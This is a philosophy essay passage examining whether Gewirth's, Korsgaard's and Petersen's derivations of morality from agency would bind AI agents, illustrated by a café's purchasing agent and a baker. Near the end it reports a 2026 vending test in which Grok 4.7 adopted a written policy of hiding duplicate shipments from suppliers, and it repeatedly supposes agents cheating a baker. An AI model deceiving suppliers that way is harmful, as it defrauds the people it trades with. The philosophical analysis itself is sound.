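"Good" in the second step means worth doing in the agent's own view, not morally good, since even a burglar thinks his burglary is worth carrying out. Freedom means controlling one's behavior by one's own unforced choice, which violence, coercion and deception can prevent. Well-being includes life and health, security against theft and broken promises, and things that expand what a person can do, such as education and income. Gewirth also requires agents to help people who can't secure these goods themselves, if they can do so without comparable loss to themselves, so an agent that saw smoke coming from the bakery would have to call the fire brigade.

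*Gewirth's Argument* (2021), a Pomona College course handout, sets out Gewirth's indirect proof of the fifth step. Suppose I deny that others ought to leave my freedom and well-being alone. Then I accept that others may take them away, and so that it is permissible for me to go without them. This contradicts my earlier claim that I must have them.

Critics can answer that needing something badly is different from having a claim to it. A chess player must protect her king, but she doesn't think her opponent ought to leave it alone. In *Can Utilitarianism Justify Any Moral Rights?*, Gewirth says that his "must" is a prescription, not a dispassionate remark about means and ends. That doesn't answer the chess example, because a player can be desperate to save her king and still think her opponent is free to attack it.

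The argument moves from "I must value my own agency" to "I must value yours" between the sixth and seventh steps. Until then the right is only prudential, meaning that the agent claims it to protect its own purposes. Consistency then requires the agent to accept that the baker has equally good grounds for claiming the same right for herself. It doesn't obviously require the agent to act on her claim. If the agent demands a discount because the café needs one, it has to admit that she can demand the full price because she needs that, but each can accept the other's reasons and keep haggling.

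Some AI researchers have taken up Gewirth's argument because it assumes so little. *Safety without alignment* (2023) states that if the argument holds, its principle binds any artificial general intelligence as well as any human. The paper describes much of its proposal as a research plan. In *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories*, Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2019) encoded the argument in a formal logic so that a computer could check it, and they found and fixed some minor problems.

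A check like this can show that the conclusion follows from the premises as written, but the critics dispute what those premises should be. A machine could also have a correct proof that it ought not to cheat the baker and still cheat her. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller describe the proposed safeguard as applying to agents designed to follow the principle, so the designers would still have to make the machine act on the proof.

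### From valuing anything to valuing humanity

Korsgaard begins with people's ability to reflect on their desires. A person who wants bread can ask whether wanting it is a good enough reason to eat it, while an animal just eats it. To answer, she needs what Korsgaard calls a practical identity, a description under which she values herself, such as friend, baker or citizen. A baker gets up at three in the morning because she is a baker, and she doesn't sell stale loaves as fresh because she couldn't live with herself if she did.

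A baker can stop being a baker, but she can't give up every identity of this kind, because she would then have no reason to do anything. She needs one because she is human, in the sense of being a creature that reflects and has to act on reasons. Korsgaard concludes that anyone who takes any reason seriously must value their own humanity.

This does not yet show that I have obligations to anyone else. Korsgaard agrees with the critics that consistency can't show it. Consistency can make me admit that your humanity matters to you as mine does to me, but it doesn't make your reasons into reasons for me. She adds that even if consistency did require me to treat you well, it would give the wrong result, because I would owe this to myself and owe nothing to you.

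In a later essay, *Valuing Our Humanity*, she writes that people treat what is good for them as good absolutely, and in doing so express the value they place on themselves. If that is right, little more is needed to bring in other people, since anyone has reason to pursue what is good absolutely. But an egoist needn't see its projects this way. The café's agent can work hard to lower the café's costs without supposing that the baker has any reason to want them lower.

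### Whether reasons are public

Korsgaard's main answer is that reasons are public, an idea she borrows from Ludwig Wittgenstein's argument about private language. Suppose a man invents a word for a sensation he could never describe to anyone, and his only test for using the word correctly is that he feels like using it. He can never be wrong, so the word has no meaning. Korsgaard thinks that a reason, like a meaning, must be something a person can fail to live up to, and that whatever binds one person in this way could bind another.

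She also points out how hard it is to shut other people out. If someone calls your name in the street, you can walk on, but you will be ignoring them. If one stranger is tormenting another, the victim can ask the tormentor how he would like it if someone did that to him. She then uses Nagel's argument about stepping on someone's foot to conclude that if the tormentor would think a person treating him this way ought to stop, he ought to stop too.

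Social interaction has a larger role in Korsgaard's version than in Gewirth's, whose agent could go through all seven steps alone. For Korsgaard, the victim puts the tormentor under an obligation by speaking, so the obligation arises partly through their interaction.

The argument is weakest where it moves from understanding a reason to sharing it. A poker player can understand why her opponent wants her to fold without having any reason to fold herself. Korsgaard replies with an example in which a student asks to see a teacher, the teacher is busy and suggests three o'clock tomorrow, and the student agrees. Korsgaard thinks it natural to say that they have reasoned together to a single decision, and unnatural to say that each has privately consulted their own interests and announced the result. That seems right about the student and the teacher. But two people bargaining hard over the price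 of flour can have the same kind of exchange, and the second description may be accurate for them.

Ben-Moshe, in *An Adam Smithian Account of Humanity*, notes that critics have repeatedly attacked this part of Korsgaard's argument. He defends a qualified version of her conclusion by drawing on Adam Smith, who based morality on people's ability to enter into one another's feelings. This may better explain how humans come to value one another, but it helps less with an artificial agent, which may have no such feelings.

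Having to give reasons still constrains an agent somewhat, because it can't answer the baker's complaints and also treat her as a mere object. But it can tell her, as it could tell Singer, that it works for the café's owner.

### Agents and shmagents

Enoch (2006) argues in *Agency, shmagency* that even if moral norms did follow from being an agent, they would bind only those with a reason to be agents, just as the rules of chess bind only people with a reason to play chess. He imagines a "shmagent", which is very like an agent but lacks whatever aim is supposed to make something an agent. When told that it must accept certain norms to count as an agent, the shmagent replies that it doesn't mind not counting as one.

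Ferrero (2009), in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*, replies that people cannot stand outside agency the way they can stand outside chess. Someone who leaves the chessboard to make soup is still acting for reasons, and anyone who asks whether there is a good reason to be an agent is already exercising agency. People can fall asleep, or even decide to end their lives, but that decision is itself an exercise of agency.

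Enoch suggests that the shmagent might take part half-heartedly, without accepting the aims of agency as its own. Ferrero answers that someone can pretend to play chess without playing it, but can't pretend to act without acting, because pretending is itself something people do on purpose. A being that truly didn't care about reasons couldn't raise Enoch's objection, and could at most make the right sounds, like a parrot trained to recite them.

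*Doing Away with the "Shmagency" Objection to Constitutivism* offers another reply, which is that agency could give agents reasons even if nobody had a reason to be an agent. Parenthood seems to work like this, since a man may have had no good reason to become a father and still have a strong reason to feed his child.

These replies are fairly convincing, but they only defend whatever norms follow from agency, and Ferrero says he isn't trying to derive any. The inescapable norms might be modest ones that a competent swindler also follows, such as taking the necessary means to one's ends.

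The replies also matter less to the baker than to philosophers. Ferrero is right that a being indifferent to reasons poses no challenge to a theory of reasons, but it could still take the baker's money. He also thinks that such a being would resemble an agent for long only in extraordinary circumstances. Language models may be such a case. Because they learned from human writing, they can ask for reasons, offer them and run a business for a year, whether or not they are agents in the constitutivists' sense.

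### Goals that a machine has to work out

In *Superintelligence as superethical*, Steve Petersen (2016) argues that a machine with a complicated goal would have to work out what the goal was, and that doing so would draw it toward the goals of others. His argument is specifically about machines and doesn't depend on showing that every agent must be moral.

Petersen starts with a machine designed to make as many paperclips as possible. Its programmers could not settle in advance every question about what counts as a paperclip, such as whether staples count, or clips too small to hold paper, or clips that nobody is left to use. The machine therefore has to learn its final goal. But to learn anything, it needs a standard for telling better answers from worse ones, and that standard seems to be its real final goal. Petersen's solution is for the machine to adjust its goals and beliefs until they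 are coherent, treating none of them as beyond revision.

A coherent plan also has to hold over time. The philosopher Sharon Street imagines a woman named Hortense who, like Parfit's man, doesn't care about pain she will feel on a future Tuesday. She books painful surgery for a Tuesday to save on anesthetic. She knows she will be horrified on the day, so she might have to hire thugs to drag her to the hospital. Petersen thinks we hesitate to call her a single agent. The boundaries of an agent are even harder to draw in software, because a program can copy itself or move to another computer. He suggests that what matters to such an agent is that its successors carry on the same project.

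Petersen then argues that if a machine's successors continue its project, the machine likewise continues the project of the people who built it, so their intentions help determine its goal. The designers wanted *useful* paperclips, which means keeping people alive to use them. Since no sharp line separates the designers' goals from everyone else's, the machine ends up looking for coherence among everyone's goals. He thinks this is plausibly just what ethical reasoning is.

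The first half of this argument is persuasive. If the café's owner tells her agent to keep costs low, the agent has to decide whether she meant to allow cheating, and asking what she wanted is a sensible way to find out. The argument for extending this to everyone is much weaker. The owner's goals are clearly distinct from the baker's on the price of a loaf, though the boundary may be blurred elsewhere. If the owner wants to pay 2 euros and the baker wants 2.50, "always pay 2" is as coherent a policy as "split the difference". Petersen himself mentions Allan Gibbard's example of a fully coherent Caligula who wants as much suffering as possible.

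Petersen puts the chance that superintelligent machines would automatically be ethical at about 30%. His estimate is low partly because the argument needs several plausible claims to all be true. Six independent claims that are each 82% likely have only about a 30% chance of all being true. He also allows an exception for machines whose goals are simple enough to specify completely, and says people would still be in serious trouble in that case. In *Machines learning values* (2020), he still considers it unclear how any intelligent system could learn its final values.

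### If machines outgrew their makers' values

In "The Singularity" (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers considers what Kant's view would mean for an intelligence explosion, in which machines design more intelligent machines, which then do the same. If more intelligence brings more rationality, and full rationality brings morality, then the explosion in intelligence would also be an explosion in morality. The resulting machines would presumably be benign.

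But if that view is right, the machines would also be harder to control, because a more rational machine might reject its makers' values as irrational. If Hume was right instead, a machine's values could stay as its designers set them, and any mistake in those values could be disastrous. Chalmers warns that if a powerful system valued scientific progress but was neutral about human existence, people couldn't expect to survive in the long run. He leans towards Hume, though he isn't certain.

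He also sees two ways the Kantian hope could fail even if Kant was right about morality. A system might be intelligent without being rational, as Bostrom also argues. Or Kant's kind of rationality might have morality built into it, in which case a machine could become far more intelligent without acquiring that kind of rationality. Dung points out in *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?* that an opponent of the orthogonality thesis must show that moral reasoning and knowledge limit which final goals a system has. Even if Gewirth's argument is sound, it shows only what a rational agent must accept.

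A morality derived from agency might also cover fewer people than most of us would like. Gewirth's rights belong to beings that act for purposes or can be expected to, and the baker's father may one day be too ill to have purposes. The argument would also give rights to the café's agent if it really had purposes. An owner who relied on Gewirth to stop the agent from cheating suppliers would then have to ask whether clearing its memory every night violated those rights.

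### Whether present systems set ends

Gewirth's agent makes unforced, informed choices for the sake of something it considers worthwhile. Korsgaard's agent can step back from its impulses and values itself under some description. The essay *What might superintelligences value?* remarks that any Kantian convergence on shared values would apply only to rational agents with conscious goals, plans and values, and that a machine could be highly efficient without them.

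*Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical* (2018) defines autonomy so strictly that its conclusion follows almost automatically. On its account, a movement counts as a free action only if the reasons behind it hold for everyone, so an autonomous machine is an ethical one. A machine that cheats a baker is then no counterexample, because it doesn't count as autonomous, but the baker loses the same amount of money whether it does or not.

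Recent tests show models doing some of what the arguments require. In the 2026 vending tests, Grok 4.7's written policy of hiding duplicate shipments looks like a maxim that fails Kant's first test, since suppliers would start counting shipments if every buyer did the same. But the goal of making as much money as possible came from the instructions, so although the models were clearly choosing means, it is less clear that they had set an end.

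A human employee also gets her goals from someone else, so being given a goal doesn't prove that an agent has no ends of its own. But she usually has reasons for taking the job, and she could leave. Researchers could look for something similar by telling a model to lose as much money as possible. If it did so as readily as it pursued profit, profit was never its end in the sense Gewirth needs. They could also give different models the same instructions and see what each adds. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro differed in the last round of Affonso's games, which is a little evidence of this kind because the payoffs can't explain the difference, though it might be only a habit left by training.

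Even a system that did set ends might not need what Gewirth thinks every agent needs. If the owner asks an agent to place Friday's bread order and then delete itself, the agent needs power and a working connection until Friday, and nothing afterward. Humans nearly always have further purposes, so they can't be indifferent to their own freedom and health. An agent with a single short task could be indifferent to them, and it would then have no lasting claim of its own to extend to the baker.

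Defenders of the strict "must" therefore face a difficulty about what "agent" means. If an agent is anything that pursues a goal and plans how to reach it, present systems plausibly qualify, but such an agent could still cheat. If an agent is a being that reflects on its ends and sees itself as one person among others, the derivation of morality from agency looks much stronger, mainly because seeing oneself that way is already close to taking a moral point of view. But software could keep interacting with people, for example by buying bread from them, without ever becoming that kind of agent.

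Dealing with people might help turn a system into an agent. A supplier who says "you promised on Monday to pay by Friday" is asking the system to treat Monday's promise as its own. A system that had to respond to such demands for years, and could remember its responses, would have some use for a settled idea of what it was and what it wouldn't do. But Korsgaard allows that people can see themselves as members of a family or a nation, or simply as stewards of their own interests, and that each identity brings different obligations. A system that came to see itself as the café's loyal buyer would also have an identity, and might still keep the baker's 400 euros.
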